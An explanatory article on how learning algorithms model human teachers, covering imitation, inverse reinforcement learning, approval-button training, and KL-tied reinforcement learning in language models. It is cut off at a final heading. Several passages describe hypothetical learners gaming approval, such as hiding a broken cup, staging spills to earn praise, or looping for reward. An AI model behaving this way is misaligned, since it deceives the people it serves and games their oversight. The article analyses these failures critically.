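# How learning algorithms model a human teacher, and how such models can be compared

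## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to have a model of its teacher?

Some machines learn their task from a person. A robot arm repeats a movement that its owner has shown it, a game character changes its play after someone presses a "good" or "bad" button, and a program learns a preference from someone's choice between two results. Engineers use these methods when they cannot specify the task in advance. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017), a survey of the field, lists the usual reasons: a product's many users want different things, nobody can foresee every situation it will meet, and even a familiar task can be hard to express in terms of a robot's inputs and outputs.

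The teacher is the person the algorithm learns from, whether or not they mean to teach anything. The learner is the algorithm, program or robot meant to do what the teacher wants. A teacher signal is anything the teacher does that the learner uses as evidence, such as a demonstration, a button press or a choice.

A teacher model is a set of assumptions, stated or built in, about how teacher signals arise from what the teacher wants. Every algorithm that learns from a teacher in order to do what the teacher wants has one, because even the simplest signals need interpreting. Cederborg points out that a learner that simply copies the teacher already rests on assumptions about how the teacher's actions relate to what the teacher would like *the learner* to do. A learner that maximizes the number of presses on an approval button minus the number on a disapproval button also depends on assumptions,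 since this difference measures success only if people use the buttons in a particular way.

The idea grew out of robotics. Cederborg's thesis, *A Formal Approach to Social Learning*, describes a robot that learned words by imitation. It watched one person respond to another's words or gestures, and had to work out without labels how many words there were and which demonstration answered which word. In another experiment, a learner estimated its task and the meaning of the teacher's comments at the same time. *A social learning formalism for learners* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) proposed a common notation for all such cases, with gaze, speech, demonstrations and button presses as members of one class. It was also motivated by earlier experiments in which people pressed a reward button to encourage a robot that had just done badly, although the robot's algorithm did not interpret rewards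 as encouragement.

### What the teacher wants, and how it shows

A policy is the rule a learner or teacher uses to pick an action in each situation. A reward function gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of the video game Pac-Man whose reward function is a short list: 10 points for a food pellet, minus 1 for every time step, 500 for clearing the board and minus 500 for being caught by a ghost. A robot that clears someone's dinner table has no such list, and the closest substitute is that person's preferences.

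Cederborg and Oudeyer write u* for that missing function. It takes a state of the world and an action of the learner and returns a number, higher where the teacher would like the action better if they were fully informed about it. The learner never sees u*. It sees signals, and the process that produces them goes by the name Ω (omega). Ω has three inputs:

- the present situation, which means the state of the world together with what the learner has just done;
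- the history of the interaction so far;
- what the teacher wants, that is, u*.

The teacher model outputs a signal that is partly random, because people do not react identically every time. In one example, the teacher's demonstrations are perfect with probability 0.8 and random otherwise. In another, the teacher responds to each action with a number equal to the value of that action minus the average value of the learner's previous six actions.

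A learning algorithm is a map from histories to policies. It takes everything that has passed between the learner and the teacher and returns a rule for acting.

If a learner knew Ω, it could use probability theory to work out u*. The likelihood of a signal under a hypothesis is the probability that the signal would occur if the hypothesis were true. To update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the signal it observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A hypothesis gains probability to the extent that the signal was more likely under it than under its rivals.

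Suppose a teacher demonstrates the action they want with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks at random between two actions, A and B. The learner starts out considering A and B equally likely to be the one the teacher wants. A teacher who wants A will show A with probability 0.9 (0.8 on purpose, plus half of the remaining 0.2 by chance), while a teacher who wants B will show A with probability 0.1. One demonstration of A therefore raises the learner's probability that the teacher wants A from 50 to 90 per cent, and a second raises it to nearly 99. A learner that assumed every demonstration was perfect would be certain after the first one and could not explain a later demonstration of B.

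For choices, researchers often fill in Ω with a formula that bears the name of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

P(option) is proportional to exp(β × reward of the option)

The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one and grows steeply. Dividing each option's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all the options gives the probabilities. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. With two options worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one half the time when β is 0, 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 5. Such a Boltzmann-rational teacher makes mistakes, but fewer when the difference between the options is large. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a great deal of behaviour can be interpreted as a choice guided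 by reward, including demonstrations and comparisons as well as pushing a robot away or turning it off.

The value of β belongs to the teacher model, and a lot hangs on it. Suppose the learner sees someone choose A over B once, and wonders whether A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 or the other way round. With β at 5 the choice all but settles the matter. With β at 1 there remains better than one chance in four that the person prefers B, and with β at 0 the choice carries no information. The behaviour is the same in each case. (The formula also turns up on the other side of the exchange: Cederborg and colleagues let their Pac-Man learner pick its own exploratory moves by it. There it describes the learner, and has no bearing on what the teacher meant.)

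### Teacher models that nobody wrote down

Few programs define Ω explicitly. A programmer may just write an update rule, such as "after a plus, make that action more likely". That rule still determines a map from history to policy, and we can ask what sort of teacher the map would be right for.

Cederborg and Oudeyer reach this point by starting from an idealised world in which the teacher can consult a function u* and the learner knows Ω. They then remove the simplifications over seven steps, so that, for example, the learner no longer knows Ω and the teacher no longer sees everything. The last step removes u* as well, since there is no reason to think that a real person has such a function. This changes nothing for the learner, which never had access to u*. The learner still has a program that turns observations into policy changes, and that program is the teacher model. Cederborg and Oudeyer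 call it an "interpretation hypothesis", and they apply the name even to a fixed, improvised update rule. Such a rule is also a hypothesis, though its details are hard to see and no observation ever revises it.

How a learning algorithm handles a teacher's silence can easily look like an implementation detail, but it reflects an assumption about the teacher. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) tested two learners that both score a plus as 1 and a minus as −1. One, modelled on an algorithm named TAMER, skips every try that got no feedback. The other, modelled on a chat-room agent named COBOT, enters a zero. If an action gets two pluses and two silences, it averages 1 for the first learner and 0.5 for the second. The two rules differ by only a line or so of code, but skipping is right for a teacher whose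 silences are accidental, while entering a zero is right for one who stays silent when an action is middling.

Silence is also common. The 26 volunteers who judged Pac-Man's moves for Cederborg and colleagues gave no feedback on about 30 per cent of them. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) describe a broader pattern in the earlier algorithms, which treat feedback as numeric reward to maximise and assume that all trainers give it in the same way.

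### Six tries and a seventh

An invented log shows how much can depend on the teacher model. A robot is learning to clear a table while a person gives it feedback with a plus and a minus button. The robot can carry the cups one at a time (action A), carry them in a stack, which takes half as long (action B), or use a tray, which takes as long as A and which it has never used (action C).

| Try | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
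|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A | A | A | A | B | B |
| Response | plus | plus | silence | silence | minus | silence |

What should the robot do on its seventh try? Every reading below puts A ahead of B so far, yet they recommend different things.

A learner can treat the teacher's presses as points, with a plus worth 1, a minus worth −1 and silence worth 0. A has earned two points in four tries, or half a point per try. B has lost half a point per try, and C has no record. A learner that adds up points keeps choosing A and does not count the time that B would save.

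**Silence as "correct".** Some people speak up mainly to complain. Loftin and colleagues give a model that can express this. The teacher first judges whether the action was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. The teacher then presses the matching button or stays silent. The probability of silence is μ+ after an action that the teacher thinks right, and μ− after one that the teacher thinks wrong. Let ε be 0.2, as in their simulations, and give the complaining teacher a μ+ of 0.9 and a μ− of 0.1. The likelihoods come out as follows:

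| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| plus | 8% | 2% |
| minus | 18% | 72% |
| silence | 74% | 26% |

If each action starts at even odds of being right, applying Bayes' rule to the log raises the probability for A above 99 per cent, because its two silences now count as approval. B, with one complaint and one silence, is at 42 per cent. A is therefore safe, and B is uncertain but worth another try, since stacking would halve the time. Silence would raise B's probability to 67 per cent, and another complaint would lower it to 15 per cent. Trying the tray can wait, because it is no faster than A, which is almost certainly right.

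Swapping the two silence rates gives a teacher who mainly praises. Silence from this teacher counts against an action, so on the same log A drops to 66 per cent and B to 8 per cent. Teachers who mainly praise seem to be much more common. In studies where people trained an animated dog, Loftin and colleagues classed 125 participants as mainly rewarding, 6 as mainly punishing and 93 as doing both. A designer who knows nothing else about the robot's owner would therefore be rash to assume a teacher who mainly complains. With these numbers, the log is also about three times as probable under the praising teacher as under the complaining one, so a learner might be able to use its own history to choose between teacher models.

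The teacher may instead use a plus to mark progress. Suppose this teacher compares each try with the average of the two before it, and presses a button only when the difference is larger than 0.3. Suppose also that whatever the robot did before the log was worth 0, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5. The first A is then an improvement of 1 and the second an improvement of 0.5, so each gets a plus. After that, each A is compared with two earlier A's, and the teacher is silent. The first B is a drop of 0.5 and gets a minus. The second B is a drop of only 0.25, because one of the two tries before it was also a B, so the teacher is silent again. This model reproduces all six responses.

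Adding the same amount to all of these values, or subtracting it from them, would leave the log unchanged, so the log doesn't show whether A is excellent or only the best of several poor options. The two silences for A indicate that repeating A is no better than A. More tries of A and B could only confirm which of them is better, so the robot has to try the tray to find out whether it can please this person more.

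The seventh action is therefore A if presses are points, B if silence means "correct", and C if a plus means progress. All three are fairly ordinary ways for a person to use two buttons. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention others. The teacher may compare the latest action with the best one they have seen, the best one possible, or the previous seven tries instead of the previous two.

### Learners with a different purpose

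Whether a learner has misread the log depends on what the learner is for. Cederborg separates learners that interpret a teacher in order to do what the teacher wants from learners whose goal, explicit or implicit, is to get something out of the teacher. The second kind includes an animal that imitates people because imitation earns it food, and a robot that watches people to widen the range of effects it can produce in the world. Both may need a model of the human, as may a program that competes against one, but that model is judged by how much food, how many effects or how many wins it brings, which the learner can measure for itself. A robot that is trying to clear a table as its owner would like cannot measure its success directly, and the comparison of teacher models concerns only learners in that position.

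Whether the same code contains a model of its teacher can depend on what the designer wants. If the designer wants a program that gathers as many presses as it can, adding up presses involves no claim about people, and any unexpected way of getting more of them is, in Cederborg's phrase, "a clever and appreciated trick". If the designer wants the table cleared to the owner's liking, the same sum is a hypothesis about the owner, which can be false.

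## What does copying a teacher assume about the teacher?

The most direct way to learn from a person is to copy what they do. The standard form of this is behavioural cloning, in which engineers record the situations a teacher meets and the action the teacher takes in each, then train a policy to reproduce those actions. The program doesn't represent a goal, so its assumptions about the teacher are in the training rule.

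That rule is usually maximum likelihood. Write π(a | s) for the probability that a policy picks action a in situation s. Given n recorded pairs of situation and action, the learner searches for the policy with the highest value of

π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

This product is the probability that the policy would do everything the teacher did if put in the same situations. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction seven times and right three times. For a policy that turns left with probability p, the likelihood of these turns is p⁷(1 − p)³, which is largest at p = 0.7. The clone therefore turns left 70 per cent of the time, whether the driver turned right by mistake, to run an errand or out of preference.

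When an action is a quantity, such as the angle of a steering wheel, engineers often assume that the teacher's action is the right action plus a random error that follows a bell curve (Gaussian noise). Maximum likelihood then picks the average of the teacher's actions. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe a series of experiments in which robots learned under this assumption and reproduced smooth arm movements well. A learner can also take whichever action the teacher chose most often, ignoring proportions and averages.

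These rules suit different teachers. Copying the proportions is right if the teacher wants the learner to vary its behaviour just as they do. Averaging is right if the teacher's errors cancel out, and taking the most frequent action is right if no single mistake is more common than the correct action. All of them assume that the teacher wants the learner to do what the teacher did, apart from some noise. That is sometimes true, as when someone shows a robot a dance and wants those movements themselves, not a further result that the robot could reach by other means.

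Cederborg gives two cases where the noise assumption is false. In one, a person shoots a basketball and misses most of the time. Suppose three shots in ten go in and the other seven land half a metre short because the player is tired. A learner that reproduces the mix will score three times in ten. A learner that averages the landing points will aim 35 centimetres short of the centre of a hoop about 45 centimetres across, and will never score. A learner that copies the most frequent result will never score either. If the seven misses had been scattered evenly around the hoop, the average would have been at its centre. Whether the noise assumption helps or harms the learner therefore depends on how the player tends to miss, which the assumption takes for granted.

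Someone watching the player would not have this trouble, because they would see the grimace after each miss. Cederborg and Oudeyer propose that learners use facial expressions, body language and what the teacher says afterwards to guess which demonstrations failed. They point out that even imperfect guesses can be better than treating every attempt as a success.

In the other case, a teacher sits in front of the television eating candy. They carry out the movement as intended, but they may not want the learner to do the same, or like what the candy does to their teeth. A better description of the situation would not help, because the learner could work out exactly when this person watches television and which candy they reach for, and still misunderstand them. The teacher also isn't trying to show anyone anything, unlike someone who picks an action because it makes a good lesson.

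### Why closeness is a poor definition of success

Researchers have built this problem into their definitions of a successful imitator, as well as into their choice of training rule. Cederborg examines two influential definitions. In an algebraic account of imitation from 2000, Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn define a distance between the states of the imitator and its surroundings and those of the demonstrator. The smaller the imitator makes this distance, the more successful it is, and a distance of zero is optimal imitation.

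If the learner has the same body as the basketball player and stands on the same spot, a shot that misses exactly as the player's did has a distance of zero. Missing is then the optimal action by definition, and a shot that goes in counts as an error, no matter how much the player would have preferred it.

In a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration, Brenna Argall and colleagues treat demonstrations as the output of a function from situations to actions, and define the learner's goal as approximating that function. They know that people demonstrate badly, and suggest that designers filter out poor demonstrations, smooth them statistically or have the learner ask for feedback. Cederborg thinks these are good ideas but notes that they do not fit the definition. A learner that improves on its teacher after filtering has moved away from the function it was supposed to approximate. Filtering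 also fails when none of the demonstrations is good enough. For example, a person might try to teach a robot to throw a ball as far as possible when the robot could throw it much further than any human.

Someone also has to choose how to measure the distance between the learner's action and the teacher's. Cederborg and Oudeyer use the example of a child copying an adult who claps. The child could hold its hands at the same height above the floor as the adult's, or hold its arms at the same angles. If the angles match, the child's hands start closer together, so it cannot match the pace of the clapping, the speed at which the hands meet, and the way their speed rises and falls during the movement all at once. Which of these differences matters depends on what the adult cares about, so a designer who specifies the distance has already decided what the learner was supposed to find out.

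### Teachers who pursue a goal imperfectly

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a different teacher model, which assumes that some reward function drives a person's behaviour, and tries to recover that function from the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) states the problem for optimal behaviour. Taken literally, this assumes the teacher never makes mistakes. Many reward functions can also fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal).

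Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption to an expert who is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to maximise a reward. They describe each situation by a list of features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner does not know the weights. It can, however, count how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average, with later moments counting for less. Call that list of totals μ and the list of weights w. The expert's total reward is then w · μ: multiply each total by its weight and add up. A learner whose totals are the same as the expert's earns the same reward *whatever the weights are*. The algorithm searches for such a match:

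1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of situations. In one experiment, they compared their algorithm with several kinds of copying on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The grid was divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward, and moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. One copier repeated whatever the expert had done in the same square and moved at random in squares where it had never seen the expert. Two others kept a single rule for each region, using either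 the proportions of the expert's moves or the most frequent one. The algorithm came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copiers needed, and the copiers with one rule per region never came close. The likely reason is that there is much less to learn about the goal than about the behaviour. Here the goal consists of 64 numbers, while a full record of the behaviour needs an entry for each of 16,384 squares.

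Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each. In one, which they labelled "nasty", they hit as many other cars as possible. The learner picked up all five styles, including this one. It gave collisions a positive weight and collided slightly more often than its teacher had. This was a success because the experimenters wanted a copy of each style. It would have been a serious failure if the teacher had simply driven badly and wanted the learner to drive safely.

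Like the definitions of closeness, matching feature totals limits the learner to the teacher's level of performance. If one feature is "the ball went in" and the player scores three times in ten, a learner that matches the total also scores three times in ten. To do better, the learner has to maximise the reward it has inferred. Abbeel and Ng's method makes this possible, because every policy added in step 4 is the best one for some set of weights, and at least one in the final collection does about as well as the expert or better. They suggest that a person look through the collection and choose one, as they did in the driving experiment.

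Many reward functions and many mixtures of policies can produce the same totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity by choosing the probability distribution over whole courses of action that matches the teacher's totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. The result is again the Boltzmann-rational teacher, now choosing among whole courses of action, with β absorbed into the size of the rewards.

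Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to the journeys of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They learned weights for features such as road type, speed and turns, then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. In 53 per cent of these trips, the predicted route shared at least nine tenths of its distance with the one the driver took. When they instead predicted the fastest route, based on road speeds, this figure was 43 per cent.

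They also tested a rival model in which the driver applies the Boltzmann formula at every junction. The two models can make different predictions. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch of road. The whole-route model predicts that the driver takes each route a third of the time, while the junction model predicts that the driver takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The junction model got 50 per cent of the taxi trips right by the same measure. The whole-route model did slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant, which is evidence that it better describes what taxi drivers do. The test didn't measure whether passengers or drivers would have liked the predicted routes better than others.

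### Doing better than the teacher

A calculation shows what a learner can gain by inferring a reward. A teacher drives to work by one of three routes, worth 1, 0 and −1 to them, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The exponentials of these values are 2.718, 1 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 4.086, shows that the teacher takes the best route on 66.5 per cent of mornings, the middle one on 24.5 per cent and the worst on 9.0 per cent.

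A perfect clone copies these proportions, so its average reward is the same as the teacher's, 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0 − 0.090 × 1 = 0.575. A learner that knows the formula can use the proportions to work out how much the routes' rewards differ. The natural logarithm of 66.5/24.5 is about 1, so the first route must be worth about 1 more than the second. The same calculation shows that the second is worth about 1 more than the third. This learner takes the best route every morning and gets a reward of 1.

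A copier that always takes the most frequent route also earns 1, without any theory of rewards. Under the Boltzmann model the best option is always the most frequent one, so the copier and a learner that infers rewards can choose differently only when something changes. If a new road opens, the copier has no record of it, but a learner that has inferred how this driver values a mile of motorway or a left turn can estimate the value of a route that nobody has taken.

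Real machines have also outperformed their teachers. The best-known case is a model helicopter that Andrew Ng's group at Stanford taught to fly aerobatics. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a pilot's flights to help find a model of the helicopter's dynamics and a reward function. According to New Atlas, hand-written trajectories were good enough for novice-level flips and rolls but not for complex manoeuvres, so the researchers recorded expert pilots flying whole routines, which varied slightly from flight to flight. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) treats the pilot as a sub-optimal expert whose flights are evidence of a single desired trajectory, which the learner has to infer because it can't observe it directly. The program then learned to fly the helicopter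 along that trajectory, and in all cases it flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations.

This teacher model is close to the one behind averaging, since it also explains the recordings as what the teacher intended plus error. The helicopter could surpass its pilot because the model treats the deviations as mistakes to leave out. That works for a skilled pilot whose flights miss the ideal in different ways, but a mistake the pilot made on every flight would look like part of the intended flight. The group extended the idea in Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), where the helicopter performed chaos, a manoeuvre often considered the hardest in aerobatics, after the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot.

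### The candy case again

The helicopter pilot and the basketball player both know what they want but fall short of it, whereas the candy-eater does not fall short. We can see how this difference affects the two methods by replacing the three routes with three evening snack choices. A household robot is learning what to put on the table from a teacher who has candy on 66.5 per cent of evenings, fruit on 24.5 per cent and nothing on 9.0 per cent.

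The right action for the robot depends on the teacher's informed preferences, Cederborg and Oudeyer's term for what the teacher would want if they knew and understood everything they would consider relevant. Suppose these preferences conflict with the habit, so that candy is worth −1, fruit 0 and nothing 1. The behaviour still has the same pattern, and each learner treats it as before.

| Learner | Average reward, routes | Average reward, snacks |
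|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher's proportions | 0.575 | −0.575 |
| Takes the most frequent option | 1 | −1 |
| Infers a reward and maximises it | 1 | −1 |

All the learners fail on the snacks, and those that did best on the routes do worst here. The clone at least leaves the candy in the cupboard one evening in three. The learner that infers a reward concludes that the teacher values candy and treats the evenings without it as lapses. Given more freedom, it would look for better ways to supply candy. Cederborg describes the eventual result as a learner that finds "a clever new way of more effectively damaging teeth".

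The Boltzmann formula cannot fix this, because it allows only for mistakes that become rarer as they become more serious. A teacher who reliably does something they would regret on reflection breaks that rule. Watching the candy-eater for longer won't reveal whether they would regret the habit either, because another person who behaves the same way might be content with it. Cederborg suggests that the learner should not imitate in such cases and should get information another way, for example by doing something itself and seeing how the teacher judges it.

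### Imitation at the scale of language models

Language model training also begins with behavioural cloning. Developers collect a vast amount of human text and train a network by maximum likelihood to predict each piece of text from what came before it. The teachers are the people who wrote the text, most of whom did not know they were teaching. Developers commonly then train the model on example answers that people have written for that purpose.

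As with the three routes, if 9 per cent of the people who write about a question make the same mistake, a perfect predictor of their text makes it 9 per cent of the time. The likelihood does not distinguish a writer's knowledge from a writer's error. Developers can adjust a model to prefer its most probable continuations, which makes it more like the copier that takes the most frequent route. This removes rare mistakes but makes common ones more certain. Hiring careful people to write the examples changes who the teacher is, probably for the better, but the model still learns to reproduce any error those people share.

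There is still a serious argument for imitation, which the snack table partly supports. The clone did badly when the teacher model was wrong, but no worse than the teacher. A clone needs no theory of what people want, so it cannot pursue a mistaken one to extremes, and its behaviour stays close to the teacher's, which people know and have ways of handling. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very capable learner trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction, because no human has ever done so and a program that did would be imitating humans very poorly.

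Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments to the contrary. One, which they credit to David Krueger, is that a goal may be simpler to describe than the human way of pursuing it. A program trained only to copy might therefore learn the goal and pursue it outright, turning into the other kind of learner by itself. The example of the three routes suggests why this is less likely than it sounds. The hypothesis that the driver always takes the best route is simple, but it gives a probability of zero to a third of the recorded journeys, and training by maximum likelihood penalises that heavily. The more human data a learner has, the more half-hearted and mistaken attempts it contains, and the assumption that people pursue a goal perfectly predicts those badly.

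This defence covers only one kind of catastrophe. People drive badly, lie and eat too much candy, and a faithful imitator will do what people do. The defence also applies only to learners that purely imitate, and the leading language models now do more than that. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge models as reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive "base policy". They have been trained further to maximise a reward, with a penalty that grows as their behaviour becomes less probable under the base policy. The penalty is supposed to keep a model within the range of what a person might do, in case the reward doesn't match what its designers want.

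Cohen and colleagues argue that the tie can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor, one that weighs many hypotheses about how people behave. Such a predictor makes confident predictions only in situations where it has plenty of data on human behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, it must give some probability to many actions, including ones that no person would take, because its data do not yet rule them out. A reward maximiser that steers into such situations may therefore depart far from human behaviour and incur only a small penalty.

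## Should a learner try to collect as much approval as possible?

The easiest source of reward for a learning program is the teacher. The designer gives the teacher a plus and a minus button, counts the presses as 1 and −1, and has a standard reinforcement learning algorithm look for the behaviour that earns the highest total over time. The teacher doesn't have to write code or even be able to do the task. Several groups had already built robots and game characters this way when *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) pointed out that most of them treated a person's reward like any other feedback from the environment. This method models the teacher as wanting whatever behaviour earns the most approval.

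Cederborg suggests that designers can test whether they believe a learner should collect as much approval as possible by asking how they would react to some clever ways of raising the total. Suppose the owner of a table-clearing robot praises more than they scold, and stops giving feedback once the robot has cleared the table correctly ten times in a row. A robot that drops a cup on every tenth attempt will collect praise indefinitely, while one that learns quickly will soon stop receiving any. If the owner scolds more than they praise, the robot does best by being so unpleasant that the owner stops dealing with it. It can also hide a broken cup to avoid being scolded, or secretly spill something to earn praise for wiping it up.

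A designer who would call these tricks failures wants the learner to do what the teacher wants, not to collect presses, and the hidden cup shows how different those aims are. Cederborg and Oudeyer note that showing the teacher a possible mistake can lower the score a learner expects but also make that score more accurate. The learner therefore has a reason to show the cup if its goal is to find out what the teacher wants, but a reason to hide it if its goal is to collect points.

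Only a fairly capable learner can use these tricks, but experiments with people show that much simpler learners also go wrong, because people don't use the buttons the way the algorithm assumes.

### What people use the buttons for

Thomaz and colleagues built a video game in which a simulated robot named Sophie learns to bake a cake. Eighteen people trained the robot. They could not tell it what to do, but at any moment they could drag the mouse to send a green (positive) or red (negative) message with any value between −1 and 1. All but one of them taught it the task.

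On average, 69.8 per cent of a player's messages were positive. The researchers first thought this was because Sophie improved and so deserved more praise. But most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of their session, well before she was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a social being who needed encouragement, and some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have stopped sending negative messages because she didn't visibly react to them.

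Later experiments somewhat support both. Cederborg and Oudeyer cite a study in which people used the reward button less to motivate the robot when they had a separate button for that. MacQuarrie (2012) summarizes another variant, in which the robot could undo an action the player disliked. Players then felt less ignored, and the robot learned faster.

Some players were also trying to tell Sophie what to do next. The game let them attach a message to an object, and the instructions described every message as feedback. But 15 of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or empty tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing to earn that reward, so the players were presumably pointing at what she should pick up. The algorithm counted it as praise for her last move. In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave the robot a way to take guidance about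 its next action, and its learning improved significantly on several measures.

Trainers lean towards praise with learners other than Sophie too. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, re-examined the records of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers had still given them more positive reward than negative.

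### Why the dog never goes indoors

A teacher who praises generously may seem harmless, since extra praise for everything should leave the ranking of actions as it was. The trouble comes when the learner plans ahead. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually value a course of action by the rewards it will bring, with later rewards counting for less:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ the reward for the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one move later counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two moves later for 0.81.

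Suppose an owner is teaching a robot dog to walk from the gate to the house. The dog reaches the doorstep in three steps along the path, each of which earns +1. It can then go in, which ends the lesson, or jump back to the gate across a flowerbed, which earns −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if the dog goes in. If it jumps back, the round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 = 1.981. Each further round is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 times the previous one, so circling forever is worth 1.981 / (1 − 0.6561) = 5.76. A dog that maximises reward will therefore keep crossing the flowerbed and never enter the house.

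| Discount factor | Walk to the house and go in | Circle for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.76 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 50.75 |

The owner could add a reward for going in, but it would have to be large. From the doorstep, jumping back earns −1 and leads to a future worth 0.9 × 5.76, for a total of 4.18. Going in must be worth more than that, or more than 49 if the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9. An owner whose button gives one point per press is unlikely to guess this. A penalty for the flowerbed would also work if it were large enough to cancel the three pluses, but the owner would have to set it by adding up the rewards for a whole round, when they probably think they are commenting on one jump.

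### Reinforcement or communication

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a very similar task to find out what people expect of a learner. If people think a learner will try to maximise its rewards, they should avoid letting it gain rewards by going round in circles. If they instead use rewards to tell the learner which actions are correct, they have no reason to worry about this.

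In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 different cartoon dogs each take one step on a small grid. The dogs were supposed to reach a house by the path and stay out of the garden. After each step, the participant responded on a sliding scale that went from a mild electric shock to scolding, doing nothing, praise and finally a few treats. Ho and colleagues coded the scale from −1 to 1 and added up each participant's responses to the steps of a six-step loop that left the path, crossed the garden and returned to the start. The average total was +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, so a dog would have gained reward overall by walking the loop.

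When asked, 92 per cent of participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. The loop through the garden offered roughly that sequence, so by their own account a dog that simply maximised reward would have liked it. They evidently weren't thinking of the dog as a reward maximiser when they responded to it.

This could be because people were judging single steps by two dozen different dogs. In the second experiment, 37 people therefore each trained one dog over eight "days". The dog followed a script in which it gradually improved, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the round on day eight. The average total for the round fell to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave it a net reward. People also praised correct steps less as the dog improved, as if to wean it off rewards. Because the script was fixed, no participant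 saw a dog exploit their generosity, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly they would have corrected it.

Only one of the 39 people in the first experiment gave feedback that suited a reward maximiser. Seventeen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house, a pattern that neither account predicts. Most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that this group may have been teaching in stages.

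The same four researchers returned to the question in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), whose title gives their answer. People who receive rewards and punishments seem to see them in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it gets the message across. That would make little sense if punishment worked only by being unpleasant.

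### What happens to a learner that maximises anyway

Knox and Stone call the dog's problem "positive circuits", and they tested how often it arises with real trainers. For each of the 19 people who had trained the simulated car, they fitted a model that predicts how much reward that person would give for any move. They then had a program maximise the predicted reward at various discount factors (γ). The programs for all 19 trainers performed as badly as the task allows when γ was 1, and 18 of them did when γ was 0.99. These failing programs collected more predicted reward than the ones that drove the car out of the valley.

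These people had originally trained a program that looked only at immediate reward, and might have behaved differently with one that planned ahead. So Knox and Stone ran a live experiment in which 42 people taught a robot to cross a 30-square grid to reach water. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots learned the task, and the robots that failed tended to have more generous trainers. Of the 42 reward models fitted to the trainers, 35 contained at least one loop of moves that earned positive total reward.

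Trainers adapted to some extent. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most punished more than they rewarded, and one trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. But this was a poor remedy, because trainers had to discover for themselves that praise was harmful, and half of those who mostly punished still left a loop of actions that earned the learner net positive reward.

### Ignoring the future, or never ending the lesson

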